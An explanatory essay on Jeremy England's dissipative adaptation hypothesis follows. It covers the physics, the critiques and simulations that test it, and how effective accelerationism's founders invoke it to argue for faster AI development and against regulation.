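# Dissipative adaptation and its use as an argument for effective accelerationism

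## What does England's hypothesis say, and how is it derived?

Dissipative adaptation is a hypothesis in statistical physics that matter continually driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements with a history of absorbing and dissipating unusually large amounts of energy. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and wants faster development of technology, especially artificial intelligence, brought the idea into arguments about AI. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written by the movement's founders, presents dissipative adaptation as the process by which life emerged. The founders take it as evidence that the universe favours ever larger and smarter civilisations.

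Jeremy England developed the hypothesis while teaching physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Hertz Foundation's profile, *Jeremy England, PhD*, lists an undergraduate degree in biochemistry from Harvard, a doctorate from Stanford, the MIT post, and later jobs in AI at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and in research at Georgia Tech.

England's best-known result came before the hypothesis. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) set a lower bound on the heat that a thing must give off when it copies itself. That paper, published in a journal in 2013, does not contain the adaptation hypothesis. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) introduced the hypothesis that December in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, where they argued for a general tendency of this kind in many-particle systems. England restated the argument as sole author in November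 2015, under the name dissipative adaptation.

### Order and the second law

England's hypothesis concerns a collection of particles, the system, in contact with a heat bath, which is surroundings so large that they stay at one temperature T however much heat the system gives off. The particles jostle with a typical energy of kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, kT is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists measure heat and work at this scale in units of kT because rates depend exponentially on energy measured in those units. Each extra kT on an energy barrier cuts the rate at which particles cross it by a factor of about 2.7.

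Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements fit the same outward description. A gas spread through a room has far more possible arrangements than the same gas packed into one corner. Free energy is the system's energy minus the product of its temperature and entropy, and is the part that can still do work. A drive is an outside force or energy source that does work on the system, such as light of one frequency or steady shaking. The system dissipates that work when it turns it into heat and passes the heat to the bath. Entropy production is the total increase in the entropy of the system and its surroundings over a whole process.

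The second law of thermodynamics restricts only that total. Heat Q flowing into the bath raises the bath's entropy by Q/T, so a system can lower its own entropy by, say, 5k as long as it gives off at least 5 kT of heat on average. Living things do this. As Marsh (2022) explains in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, an organism has lower entropy than the materials that went into it, but it draws free energy from its surroundings, and total entropy still rises.

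The second law only allows order to form, though. We can't use it to predict which kind of order will form, or whether any will. A rock in the sun, for example, absorbs and dissipates energy without becoming more ordered.

When a system has no external drive and has had time to reach equilibrium, the Boltzmann distribution gives the relative probabilities of its arrangements. Probability falls exponentially with energy measured in units of kT, so an arrangement with 3 kT more energy than another occurs about 20 times less often. When an external drive does work on the system, the probability of an arrangement depends on where the system started and how the drive pushed it along the way, and no equally simple rule covers every case.

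Close to equilibrium, flows are proportional to the forces that drive them, as electric current is to voltage in an ordinary resistor. The chemist Ilya Prigogine showed that under these conditions a system settles into the steady state with the lowest rate of entropy production that the constraints allow. Suppose, for example, that 3 amperes flow into two resistors in parallel, one of 1 ohm and one of 2 ohms, both at the same temperature. The current splits two to one, and the pair gives off 6 watts. An even split would give off 6.75 watts, and sending all the current through the 1-ohm resistor would give off 9.

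Prigogine and others hoped that the principle would help to explain biological organisation. But Marsland and England (2017), in *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems*, recount that counterexamples soon showed its range was limited, and most living things operate well outside the regime of proportional flows. *On the validity of entropy production principles for linear electrical circuits* finds no essential difference in validity between this principle and the opposite one, that systems maximise entropy production. It calls attempts to justify either principle exactly beyond the linear regime "highly doubtful".

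### A path and its reverse

Later progress came from studying whole histories instead of single states. In 1999 Gavin Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, set out a relation that holds however hard the drive pushes. His example is a gas in a cylinder whose walls let heat through. A piston moves in at a steady rate and compresses the gas. Imagine a film of one run that shows every molecule. Now imagine the same film backwards: the piston moves out at the same rate, and each molecule retraces its track. The Crooks relation compares the probabilities of these two histories:

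P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat released to the bath along the forward path. (Crooks counts heat flowing the other way, so the original has a minus sign.) A path that releases no heat is as likely as its reverse. One that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, since e¹⁰ is roughly 22,000.

Marsland and England explain this by counting bath states. Suppose the system starts in a fixed state and the bath starts in a state picked at random from all those with the right energy. Some fraction of these bath states will produce the path in question. The laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time, so every such history has a reversed partner, and the same number of bath states produce the reversed path as the forward one. But the bath has gained heat Q by the end of the forward path, so it then has exp(Q/kT) times as many states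 available, and those that produce the reversed path are a smaller fraction of the total.

This argument assumes only that the underlying dynamics are reversible in time and that the bath starts in thermal equilibrium, or in separate parts that are each in equilibrium. The relation can fail in simplified models that leave out fast-moving details, and Marsland and England warn that chemical systems need particular care.

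The relation compares the probability of a path with that of its own reverse, not with that of rival paths. Suppose path A releases 10 kT and path B, from the same starting point, releases only 2 kT. A is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and B only about 7 times. But if A's reverse has a chance of one in ten billion and B's reverse a chance of one in a hundred, then A happens about twice in a million tries and B about 7 times in a hundred, so the path that dissipates less is far more likely. Marsh credits an anonymous referee with this objection to dissipative adaptation, and describes the idea as still somewhat controversial because it lacks a clear link between the formula and real physical systems.

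### Comparing two outcomes

To say anything about rival outcomes, England had to combine two Crooks relations. Take a system that starts in arrangement i and could reach either arrangement j or arrangement k within a fixed time. (This k labels an outcome; the one in kT is still Boltzmann's constant.) Apply the Crooks relation to every path from i to j, add up the paths, do the same for the paths from i to k, and divide one sum by the other. Conservation of energy then replaces the heat released with the work absorbed minus any energy that the system keeps. What comes out is the central equation of England's 2015 argument, which Goettems, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism*, restate in nearly this form:

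P(i→j) / P(i→k) = exp[−(E(j) − E(k))/kT] × R(j→i)/R(k→i) × A(k)/A(j)

P is the probability of the forward transition under the drive, and R is the probability of the return transition when the drive runs backwards. A(j) is the average of exp(−W/kT) over all paths from i to j, where W is the work absorbed along a path. A(k) is the same average for paths from i to k.

The energy factor is the Boltzmann factor, which favours arrangements of lower energy. The ratio of return probabilities expresses kinetic accessibility, or how easily the system gets from one arrangement to another in the time available. An outcome with an easy return is more likely because a low barrier speeds up transitions in both directions. The work factor has the average for j in its denominator, and that average shrinks as the work grows, so high absorption on the way to j raises the odds of j. If the drive is switched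 off and the system is left long enough, the accessibility and work factors both become 1, leaving only the Boltzmann distribution.

A numerical example shows how the factors trade off. Suppose j and k have equal energy, so the energy factor drops out, and every path to j absorbs 8 kT of work while every path to k absorbs 3 kT. The work factor is then e⁵, so if the two return transitions are equally likely, j is favoured by about 148 to 1. If the return from j is instead 1,000 times less likely than the return from k, k is favoured by about 7 to 1, even though it absorbed less than half as much work. A barrier about 7 kT higher is enough to cause this difference, so the system need not be exotic.

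The paths that absorb least dominate the average inside the work factor, because it is an average of exponentials. Suppose that 99 in 100 paths to j absorb 8 kT, as before, and the remaining one absorbs nothing. Mean absorption falls only from 8 kT to 7.92 kT, but the work factor falls from 148 to about 5.

Perunov and colleagues include this in their version of the argument, which also has a term for internal entropy because it compares broad classes of arrangement. They split the thermal contribution in two: the mean heat released on the way to an outcome makes that outcome more likely, and fluctuations around the mean make it less likely. The tendency they describe is therefore towards *reliable* dissipation, which distinguishes it from a principle of maximum entropy production. The paths that matter most to the average may be too rare to observe, so Perunov and colleagues average only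 over the likely paths, which requires redefining the return probabilities to match.

### From an exact equation to a hypothesis

Everything up to this point is exact, given the two assumptions behind the Crooks relation, but it is hard to use. Calculating the odds of j against k requires the return probabilities, and Perunov and colleagues concede that these require complete knowledge of the system's transition rates. Anyone with that knowledge could simulate the system instead. The return probabilities also depend on the drive, so a change of drive that raises the work absorbed on the way to j can alter them at the same time.

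The hypothesis is meant to get around this obstacle. A system of many particles has an enormous number of possible arrangements. Perunov and colleagues point out that the atoms of a blue whale could in principle form a school of smaller fish or an assortment of furniture. They argue that so many possibilities should include a large and varied set of arrangements that are all equally accessible from the starting point. Among members of this set with equal energy, the first two factors cancel, so only work separates the likely outcomes from the unlikely ones. The likely ones will be those with a history of reliably high absorption.

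In 2015, England called this assumption of equal access a "speculative hypothesis" that needs testing in particular systems. His caution is justified. The number of possible arrangements makes it plausible that a large, equally accessible set exists, but that does not mean the system ends up in it. In the worked example, j may well be more likely than every outcome that is equally hard to reach, yet less likely than k, which is easier to reach. Barriers affect the odds exponentially, just as work does, so whether absorption or accessibility decides the outcome depends on the material and the drive, and cannot be determined from the equation alone. More than a decade later, Goettems and colleagues still call dissipative adaptation a hypothesis, and they note that in one quantum model at absolute zero, the transition probability grows linearly with absorbed work rather than exponentially.

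### Over the barrier and no way back

The physical picture behind the algebra is fairly simple. Most large collections of atoms have many fairly stable arrangements, separated by energy barriers. Thermal motion alone rarely carries the system over the higher barriers, but energy from a drive can. If the system then dissipates that energy into the bath, the energy is no longer available to carry it back, so the change is hard to undo.

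Some arrangements of particles can absorb more energy from a given drive than others. A child's swing responds strongly to pushes at its own rhythm and weakly to pushes at any other. A cluster of particles likewise vibrates at frequencies that depend on its shape, and some shapes have frequencies that match the drive. The cluster changes shape mostly at random, but the changes that last tend to occur while it is absorbing and dissipating energy well. As these changes accumulate, the cluster comes to look as if something had fitted it to its surroundings.

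Perunov and colleagues work through a minimal case with one particle and three positions in a row. The positions start at the same energy, separated by barriers of equal height, so a particle in the middle is equally likely to hop left or right. A fast drive then makes the energy of the left position and of the barrier next to it rise and fall together. The climb from the left back to the middle stays the same, so the return probabilities from left and right remain equal. But the climb from the middle to the left falls to half its original height once per cycle, and most leftward hops happen then. The left position is at its lowest energy at that moment, so the particle releases heat as it lands. With barriers of 10 kT, the peak leftward rate is e⁵, or about 148, times the rightward rate, and the heat released is 5 kT, as the equation requires. Averaged over a full cycle, the leftward rate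 is still about 27 times the rightward rate.

The drive in this model was contrived to keep the return probabilities equal. Perunov and colleagues then present a second model in which heat and direction are no longer so neatly linked. Two barriers lie between the same pair of positions and move out of step, so the drive can push the particle across one and later help it back over the other. They note that much of the heat in a driven system can come from futile cycles, which return the system to where it started. Heavy dissipation alone therefore doesn't show that a system is adapting. They describe their step from one hopping particle to some 10²⁵ directions of possible change as a plausibility argument that, with so many directions available, some should happen to have the structure that turns absorbed work into one-way drift.

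Perunov and colleagues stress that the adaptation they predict does not require copying, inheritance or natural selection, and they suggest looking for it in sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes. They still see a special role for living things, which copy themselves. A structure that absorbs work well and uses it to change shape may destroy the shape that made it good at absorbing work. Copying avoids this problem because the useful pattern survives while the system as a whole changes.

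### Shards and goblets

England's 2015 account ends with warnings about how far the idea reaches. One is that a system with a history of absorbing work from a drive may not be able to keep doing so. He gives the example of a glass goblet, which rings and absorbs energy from a sound at the right pitch because its shape matches the sound. If it absorbs enough energy, it breaks. The shards have a history of exceptional absorption, as the hypothesis predicts, but they hardly respond to the sound, and England wrote that they are sometimes the most likely outcome.

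England denied that dissipation must always increase over time, because the hypothesis concerns the work a system absorbs on the way to an arrangement. The rate at which the finished arrangement dissipates can rise or fall. Close to equilibrium it falls, as the system produces extra entropy while it relaxes and then settles into the steady state that Prigogine described, where entropy production is at its minimum.

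## How well has the hypothesis held up?

England's 2013 bound on self-replication is a mathematical result, so other physicists have checked its derivation and meaning. His later hypothesis, dissipative adaptation, is a claim about how driven matter tends to behave, and only simulations and experiments can show how often matter behaves that way.

### The cost of making a copy

The bound concerns a population of replicators, which could be molecules or bacteria. Each makes copies at an average rate g and decays at an average rate δ, and the bound is

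entropy produced per copy ≥ k ln(g/δ)

Kolchinsky (2024) retraces the derivation in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*. The process starts with one replicator and the raw materials for another, and ends with two replicators. Combining the Crooks relations for all paths between these conditions shows that the entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant k, is at least the natural logarithm of the ratio of the forward to the reverse probability. Over a short time t, the forward probability is gt, where g is the replication rate. England defined decay as the new copy turning back into exactly the materials it came from, so the reverse probability is δt, where δ is the decay rate. The t cancels, leaving a minimum of ln(g/δ). A replicator that copies itself 1,000 times as often as it decays must therefore produce at least 6.9k of entropy per copy.

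In the 2012 preprint, England applied this reasoning to *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that can divide every 20 minutes. Nobody can measure how often a bacterium turns back into food, so he substituted an event he judged more likely, the spontaneous breaking of all the peptide bonds that hold its proteins together. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts about 600 years in water. With a generous allowance for the order in a new cell, the minimum heat came to about 85 kT per bond. A real cell gives off about 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum, and England concluded that the bacterium is remarkably efficient.

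England also compared RNA with DNA. He estimated that an RNA molecule that doubles every hour and has a half-life of 4 years must give off at least 7 kilocalories per mole. The copying reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, more than the reaction can supply. He noted that this fits earlier arguments that RNA came before DNA in the origin of life.

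The mathematical physicist David Ruelle assessed the work favourably. In *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015), he replaced England's random dynamics with deterministic dynamics, recovered England's relation, and found a variant that also holds for quantum systems. He praised the "beauty" of a method that derives statements about biological replication from time-reversal symmetry and rough estimates of reverse processes. But his note covers the physics, and he wrote that the biological discussion deserves further scrutiny.

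Kolchinsky supplied some of that scrutiny. He objects to reading g and δ as rates of growth and decay, and his argument starts from what happens as the population grows. If each replicator copies and decays at a fixed rate, the ratio of total copying to total decay hardly changes with the number of replicators, n. But each new replicator makes the solution more crowded with its own kind, so adding another produces less entropy. Taking this into account turns the bound into

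σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n

where σ is the entropy, in units of k, produced in making one replicator, before the correction for crowding. It is a fixed number, whereas ln n grows without limit. If σ is 20 and g is 1,000 times δ, the inequality fails once there are about half a million replicators. The laws of thermodynamics can't fail at that point, so the assumption of two fixed rates must be wrong.

In the simplest copying reaction, a replicator meets raw material and turns it into a second replicator. The exact reverse requires two replicators to meet, so its rate grows with the square of the number of replicators. A lone replicator might instead fall apart into its raw materials. But if that were the main route of decay, then by the same thermodynamics it would form mainly by spontaneous assembly from raw materials, without help from existing copies, and so would not be a replicator.

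The contradiction doesn't arise for real replicators because they decay into something else. Copying and decay are then separate reactions, and no universal law links their rates. For example, England's 4-year figure for RNA is the time water takes to break the molecule, whereas reversing the copying step requires pyrophosphate, a by-product of that step. He assumed that the true reversal is slower, in which case using the decay rate in its place would weaken the bound but leave it valid. Kolchinsky points out that at high pyrophosphate concentrations, reversal can take as little as a minute per nucleotide, so a bound based on the decay rate can fail.

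For *E. coli*, the swapped bound holds but constrains very little. About 5 in 10,000 bacteria die per generation, and they die without losing all their peptide bonds. With that death rate, the bound requires each division to produce at least 7.6k of entropy. England estimates that a division actually produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ k, more than 40 billion times as much. Even splitting a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, dissipates about 20 kT, which is more than the bound requires for a whole division.

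Kolchinsky doesn't dispute the general inequality, and his criticism is persuasive because it uses England's own framework. England's "less than three times" figure depends on comparing two events so unlikely that nobody will ever see either, and Kolchinsky warns against trusting intuition about such events. Even if the bound held, it would only set the minimum dissipation for copying, which doesn't make copying likely. To support his 2014 remark that "a great way of dissipating more is to make more copies of yourself", England also needs the adaptation hypothesis.

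### Does driven matter adapt in simulations?

The best-known test of that hypothesis is a 2017 simulation by England and Jordan Horowitz, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* describes the design. Horowitz and England simulated a mixture of 25 chemicals that react with one another, and let outside energy sources push some of the reactions. The strength of the push changed abruptly with the chemicals' concentrations, so only special combinations of concentrations could draw much energy. They picked the starting concentrations, reaction rates and rules for the push at random, and ran each mixture until it stopped changing.

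Many mixtures settled into equilibrium, but some ended far from it, cycling vigorously through reactions. The mixtures reached these rare, strongly driven states, which were in the 99th percentile for forcing among all possible outcomes, four times as often as expected. This is evidence that a driven system can reach states finely matched to its energy source without natural selection, but it doesn't make those states the normal outcome. If chance alone led to such a state in 1 run out of 100, for example, a rate four times as high would still leave 96 runs without one. England himself said that a system isn't guaranteed to acquire this structure. Michael Lässig, a physicist at the University of Cologne, called the work pioneering but thought it too early to know whether results from a small system with one set of rules would generalise.

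Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England published a simpler simulation in the same month. Its particles formed and broke bonds while an external force pushed them at a fixed frequency. Over time, their bonds shifted into arrangements that resonated better with the force, and the particles absorbed more energy. Marsh discusses this "toy chemical" model right after the referee's objection about rival paths. The result meets that objection for one system, since the particles moved towards resonance when rival arrangements were available. It doesn't show how common such systems are, and nothing in the simulation copies itself.

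Physicists have since developed quantum versions of the hypothesis. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (Valente, Brito and Werlang, 2021) models a system with two low-energy states and one high-energy state, at absolute zero. A single photon drives the system out of one low-energy state, and it can end up in the other. The probability of this switch grows linearly with the absorbed work, reaching 1 for a sharply tuned photon and equal emission rates. The reverse probability is zero because the photon interacts only with a system in the first state. The choice of photon therefore determines which way the system can switch, so the model is more a consistency check than a search among many possibilities.

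In 2026, Goettems and colleagues studied a particle that can tunnel between two wells while a drive changes their relative energy. They found that the transition probability depends on the work tied to the particle being spread across both wells, but not on work that only raises or lowers the energy of a particle in one well. So work and outcome are still linked in a quantum setting, though the link takes a different form from England's equation and the particle has only two possible outcomes.

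### Beads, silver and shaken fibres

England's 2015 account also cites laboratory results from other groups. In one experiment, 40 metal beads sat in oil under a strong voltage. From a random start, they usually gathered into branching patterns that lowered the electrical resistance and dissipated energy faster. This fits the hypothesis well, but the effect of lower resistance on dissipation depends on the power supply. Halving the resistance doubles the heat at a fixed voltage but halves it at a fixed current. An observer who saw only the branches couldn't tell whether dissipation had risen or fallen as they formed.

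In another experiment, silver nanoparticles gathered under laser light into clumps 50 to 100 nanometres across, whose shapes depended on the light's frequency and polarisation. The clumps resonated at a wavelength closer to the laser's 1,064 nanometres than single particles did. England called this tentative support, which seems right, because clumping usually shifts the resonance of silver particles towards longer wavelengths whatever the light source. A stronger test would check whether clumps grown under different wavelengths each shift towards the wavelength they grew under.

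The case closest to life involves small molecules that stack into fibres and speed up their own production. Shaking breaks long fibres, which creates more growing ends. In a shaken flask, fibres made of six-part rings could compete with fibres made of seven-part rings, which normally grow faster, perhaps because the seven-part fibres snapped less easily. Absorbed work does help a replicator here, but breakage and growth rates explain the result on their own, so it doesn't require a general law about dissipation.

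None of these systems stores information about how to build itself or evolves new functions. They support the claim that an external energy source can shape matter into forms suited to that source, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

### More heat, worse performance

If dissipation is what makes living things work, function should improve as dissipation rises. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) tests this prediction in three models.

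Their first model describes kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside cells and uses ATP as fuel. Using rates fitted to experimental data, they raised the model's ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar. Dissipation rose throughout, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. They also simulated a chemical oscillator representing the body's daily clock, and its cycles were most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation. In a model of sensory adaptation, in which feedback returns a cell's response to its normal level after a stimulus, they found no general link between dissipation and accuracy.

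Baiesi and Maes trace these results to how jump rates work. The ratio of a jump's rate to the rate of its reverse fixes the entropy released, while the overall size of the two rates measures how readily the system jumps in either direction. The drive can change both. They illustrate this with a particle pushed through obstacles. In suitable units, its heat output is 1 − e⁻ᴱ and its average speed is (1 − e⁻ᴱ)/E, where E is the strength of the push. Raising E from 2 to 10 increases the heat by about 16 per cent but cuts the speed by more than three-quarters, because the obstacles trap the particle.

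These models refute the popular version of England's hypothesis, in which more dissipation means better adaptation. They don't refute the hypothesis itself, which concerns the work a system absorbed on the way to its present state. They also show why the assumption of equal accessibility matters so much, since it holds constant how busy a route is.

Schilling, Warren and Poon (2025), in *Why life is hot*, offer a different explanation for why organisms dissipate so much. Numerical estimates suggest that the usual textbook explanation, that cells must export heat to offset their internal order, accounts for only about a hundredth of the heat. Schilling and colleagues argue that much of the rest comes from chemical cycles that cells keep far from equilibrium to control their own reactions. They estimate that one such cycle, which catches errors when cells build proteins, produces roughly 0.2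 picowatts of heat in a growing *E. coli*, out of a total of 1 to 4. The benefit of driving these cycles harder levels off, and cells seem to operate near that plateau. On this account, natural selection favours precision and speed, which produce heat as a by-product.

### What is missing for life

Several scientists told Quanta Magazine that dissipative adaptation leaves out what matters most about life. Sara Walker, a physicist at Arizona State University who studies life's origins, called it "necessary but not sufficient". She noted that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has dissipated energy for at least 300 years but, unlike living things, doesn't process information about its surroundings and respond to it. Jeremy Gunawardena, a systems biologist at Harvard, said heredity is missing. Darwinian evolution needs structures that reproduce and whose properties affect how fast they reproduce, and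 the 25-chemical simulation had none.

Eugene Shakhnovich, a Harvard chemist who had been England's undergraduate supervisor, considered England's work a potentially interesting exercise in the physics of simple systems, but called any claimed connection with biology or the origins of life "pure and shameless speculations".

England conceded much of this. He said that he was not claiming to explain where life came from, and that he preferred to avoid the question for now because the evidence is so fragmentary. He suggested only that physics alone might have given the first living or nearly living things some useful structure, which natural selection could then improve. This is a much weaker claim than his 2014 statement that life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". It is compatible with everything Walker and Gunawardena said, but it leaves the origin of life unexplained.

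### From dissipation to rattling

England's later work moved to a different quantity, rattling, which measures how strongly and randomly a driven system is shaken while in a given configuration. Pavel Chvykov and England introduced the idea, and in 2021 they and colleagues applied it to swarms of robots that settle into long-lasting, nearly repeating patterns of movement. They predicted that systems spend most of their time in configurations with low rattling.

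*A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states* (Calvert and Randall, 2023) explains the idea with a particle that diffuses along a line, faster in some places than in others. In the long run, it spends a quarter as much time at a place where it diffuses four times as fast. Rattling, R, is the logarithm of the diffusion rate in this example, and the probability of finding the particle at a place is proportional to exp(−R). This has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, with rattling in place of energy.

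Rattling measures how random a driven system's motion is, not how much energy it dissipates. A motor that spins steadily gives off plenty of heat, but its motion has little randomness. Goettems and colleagues now describe adapted structures as especially good at "either absorbing or avoiding the absorption of work". This broader description rules out much less, and it no longer implies that driven matter tends to absorb more energy.

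Calvert and Randall worked out when the prediction holds. They treat a system as jumping at random between states. The fraction of time it spends in a state is proportional to the number of visits multiplied by their average length. Rattling reflects only the average length. If each visit lasts 10 seconds in state A and 1 second in state B, and the system visits both equally often, it spends ten times as long in A. If it visits B 100 times as often, it spends ten times as long in B, and the prediction based on rattling is wrong.

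Their formula for the correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities, on logarithmic scales, is

ρ = (1 + cr) / √(1 + 2cr + r²)

Here r is the spread in the number of visits divided by the spread in their length, and c is the correlation between number and length, again on logarithmic scales. If all states receive equally many visits, r is 0 and the prediction is perfect. If number and length vary equally and are unrelated, r is 1, c is 0 and ρ is about 0.71. If r is 2 and c is −0.9, ρ is about −0.68. The formula doesn't include heat, work or a drive, and it also applies to systems in equilibrium.

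In *Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses*, Calvert and Randall (2025) show that the prediction can fail abruptly. In one model, two particles hop clockwise around a ring at a rate that depends on the number of empty sites ahead. On a large ring, the correlation is about 0.97 if extra room speeds the particles up and about −0.97 if it slows them down. In a model of disordered magnets at high temperature, changing how fast the system moves between states can flip the correlation from about −1 to about 1, even though the time it spends in each state doesn't change.

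Rattling also predicts the probabilities of states exactly for a large class of systems in the limit of many states. Calvert (2026), in *Boltzmann-like occupation of nonequilibrium steady states on dense disordered networks*, considers networks with random jump rates, in which each state connects directly to a sizeable share of all the others. As the number of states grows, visits become evenly spread among them and the predictions become exact. Such a system can produce a great deal of entropy and still occupy its states just as an equilibrium system would, so heavy dissipation need not be detectable from which states a system prefers. Most materials are unlike these networks, since each arrangement of atoms leads directly only to similar ones. Calvert also stresses that rattling cannot predict the behaviour of every driven system, because no property of a single state can.

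### Verdict on each part

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The entropy produced in a change is at least the logarithm of its forward probability divided by its reverse probability | Proved, given the assumptions behind the Crooks relation |
| The 2013 bound links any replicator's growth rate to its decay rate | Unsupported; Kolchinsky's argument rules it out as a universal law |
| A drive can lead matter into states that absorb its energy unusually well | Supported in models, with suggestive experiments |
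| Driven matter does this in general | Unsupported |
| More dissipation makes living things work better | False as a general rule, on the models of Baiesi and Maes |
| Dissipative adaptation explains the origin of life | Unsupported, and England does not claim it |
| Systems spend most time in states with low rattling | Proved for some classes of system and false for others |

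## How do e/acc's founders get from this physics to accelerating AI?

The argument from dissipative adaptation to faster AI comes mainly from Guillaume Verdon and his e/acc co-founder, who posts as bayeslord. Verdon is a Canadian physicist who studied black holes before working at Google on machine learning for quantum computers. He posted anonymously as Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, until Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. Bayeslord was still anonymous at that point.

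Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. Nadia Asparouhova reports in *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, that he admitted the announcement was partly a joke. On 10 July, he and bayeslord published the movement's main text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon recalled writing it in what he expected to be his last two weeks of holiday for a decade, because he was about to start Extropic, which designs AI chips. Extropic's chips use the random motion of electrons, which ordinary chips spend energy suppressing, to run calculations that involve probabilities.

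### The argument in seven steps

The founders wrote the *Notes* as a list of short points rather than a formal proof, so the argument below puts the main points in order. The words in brackets show what kind of claim each step makes, not whether the claim is true.

1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, in which matter "reconfigures itself such as to extract energy and utility from its environment". (Fact)
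2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. (Fact)
3. Living things replicate because more copies use up free energy faster, which makes evolution "a special case of this principle". (Fact)
4. Intelligence is the same process on a shorter timescale. It lets living things find patterns that help them to get resources. (Fact)
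5. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism steers resources to the most useful of them, so it too is "a form of intelligence". (Fact, given a broad definition of intelligence)
6. Smarter systems are better at finding resources and will therefore be "naturally statistically favored". (Forecast)
7. People should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process to accelerate. (Value)

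The word "exponentially" in step 2 comes from the Crooks relation between a path and its reverse. Verdon explained the step more fully on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He said that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely", and he credited England with the theory that life emerged for this reason. As an example, he said that a person produces far more heat than a rock of the same mass, so a universe biased towards producing entropy would also be biased towards people. This step leaves out two other factors in England's equation, energy and accessibility.

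In step 2, matter turns free energy into entropy, but in the conclusion about the "will of the universe", civilisations turn it into "utility", a word the founders never define. They also describe e/acc as "having faith" in the adaptation process and wanting to hasten its end point, which they call the technocapital singularity.

### What follows for AI

If the process favours intelligence in general, there is no reason to expect it to favour brains. The founders therefore say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon considers himself a post-humanist. He and bayeslord argue that intelligence must move into non-biological materials to spread to the stars, where most of the free energy is, and that building the technology for this is one of the best ways to speed up the growth of civilisation. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief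 that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They add that humans would not exist if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots.

Even if all this is right, the successors might have no inner experience. The founders call such machines "zombie" forms of intelligence and argue that they would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones. This argument relies on an earlier claim in the *Notes* that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, much as water turns to ice at a certain temperature. The founders posit this without giving evidence.

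They also oppose central control of AI. They want the market to find uses for new technologies, and they think heavy regulation slows progress by narrowing what people can try. Their main opponents are the effective altruists who want to slow AI down. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see advanced AI as a serious danger.

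Both founders accept some safety work. Bayeslord called reliability engineering "valuable work", as The New Atlantis reports. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that customers will then choose reliable systems. Fridman raised an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection could favour AIs over humans and lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that people currently do the selecting by running the AIs that are useful to them, much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs.

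### Variance, planning and capitalism

Much of the case against regulation doesn't depend on England's hypothesis. One part uses a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As the founders state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose that half the capital in an industry belongs to firms growing at 1 per cent a year and half to firms growing at 3 per cent. The faster firms gain share, so after a year the average growth rate has risen from 2 per cent to about 2.01. If the two rates are 0 and 4 per cent, the average also starts at 2 per cent but rises to about 2.04, an increase four times as large. If every firm grows at 2 per cent, the average doesn't change.

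The founders apply this to technologies, companies and laws. They think a rule that makes everyone do the same thing removes the variation a society needs to adapt. The theorem involves no heat or work, and fitness in it means only how fast something multiplies. Hsu suggested to Verdon that critics of fast AI development would welcome as much variance as possible, as long as the risk of disaster for humans stayed very low. Verdon answered that nobody can have both, because disruptive innovations are also rare, unpredictable events, and suppressing variance removes them too.

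The founders also argue that planning has limits, because societies are chaotic, officials see only a fraction of what happens in them, and information degrades on its way up a hierarchy. They argue that even total surveillance wouldn't solve this, because officials would still have to rely on models simple enough for people to understand. They also consider hierarchies fragile, since anyone who corrupts the top controls the rest. In the 1940s, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued without using thermodynamics that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered through an economy.

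Verdon has since told Hsu that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. He reasons that because little information reaches the top, only a little control should come back down. He gave the US Federal Reserve as an example of a body that makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies. He said some regulation of AI might eventually be acceptable, but that none is best for now.

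The idea that capitalism is intelligent comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, whom the founders credit in a footnote. Verdon told Hsu that he is "Landian" in this sense and considers capitalism "literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm". In this analogy, markets try out many firms and move capital towards those that grow, without anyone designing the result. In The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Gill Verdon Transcript* (2025), he compared this to the cells of a body, which exchange chemicals and energy and together form a working organism. The comparison does not depend on England's work on driven matter.

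### A more careful version

Verdon's slogans are less precise than his explanations. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes one in which Beff Jezos claims to be building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the movement's talk of thermodynamics as a god is part of its "meta-irony", which leaves people unsure whether it is serious.

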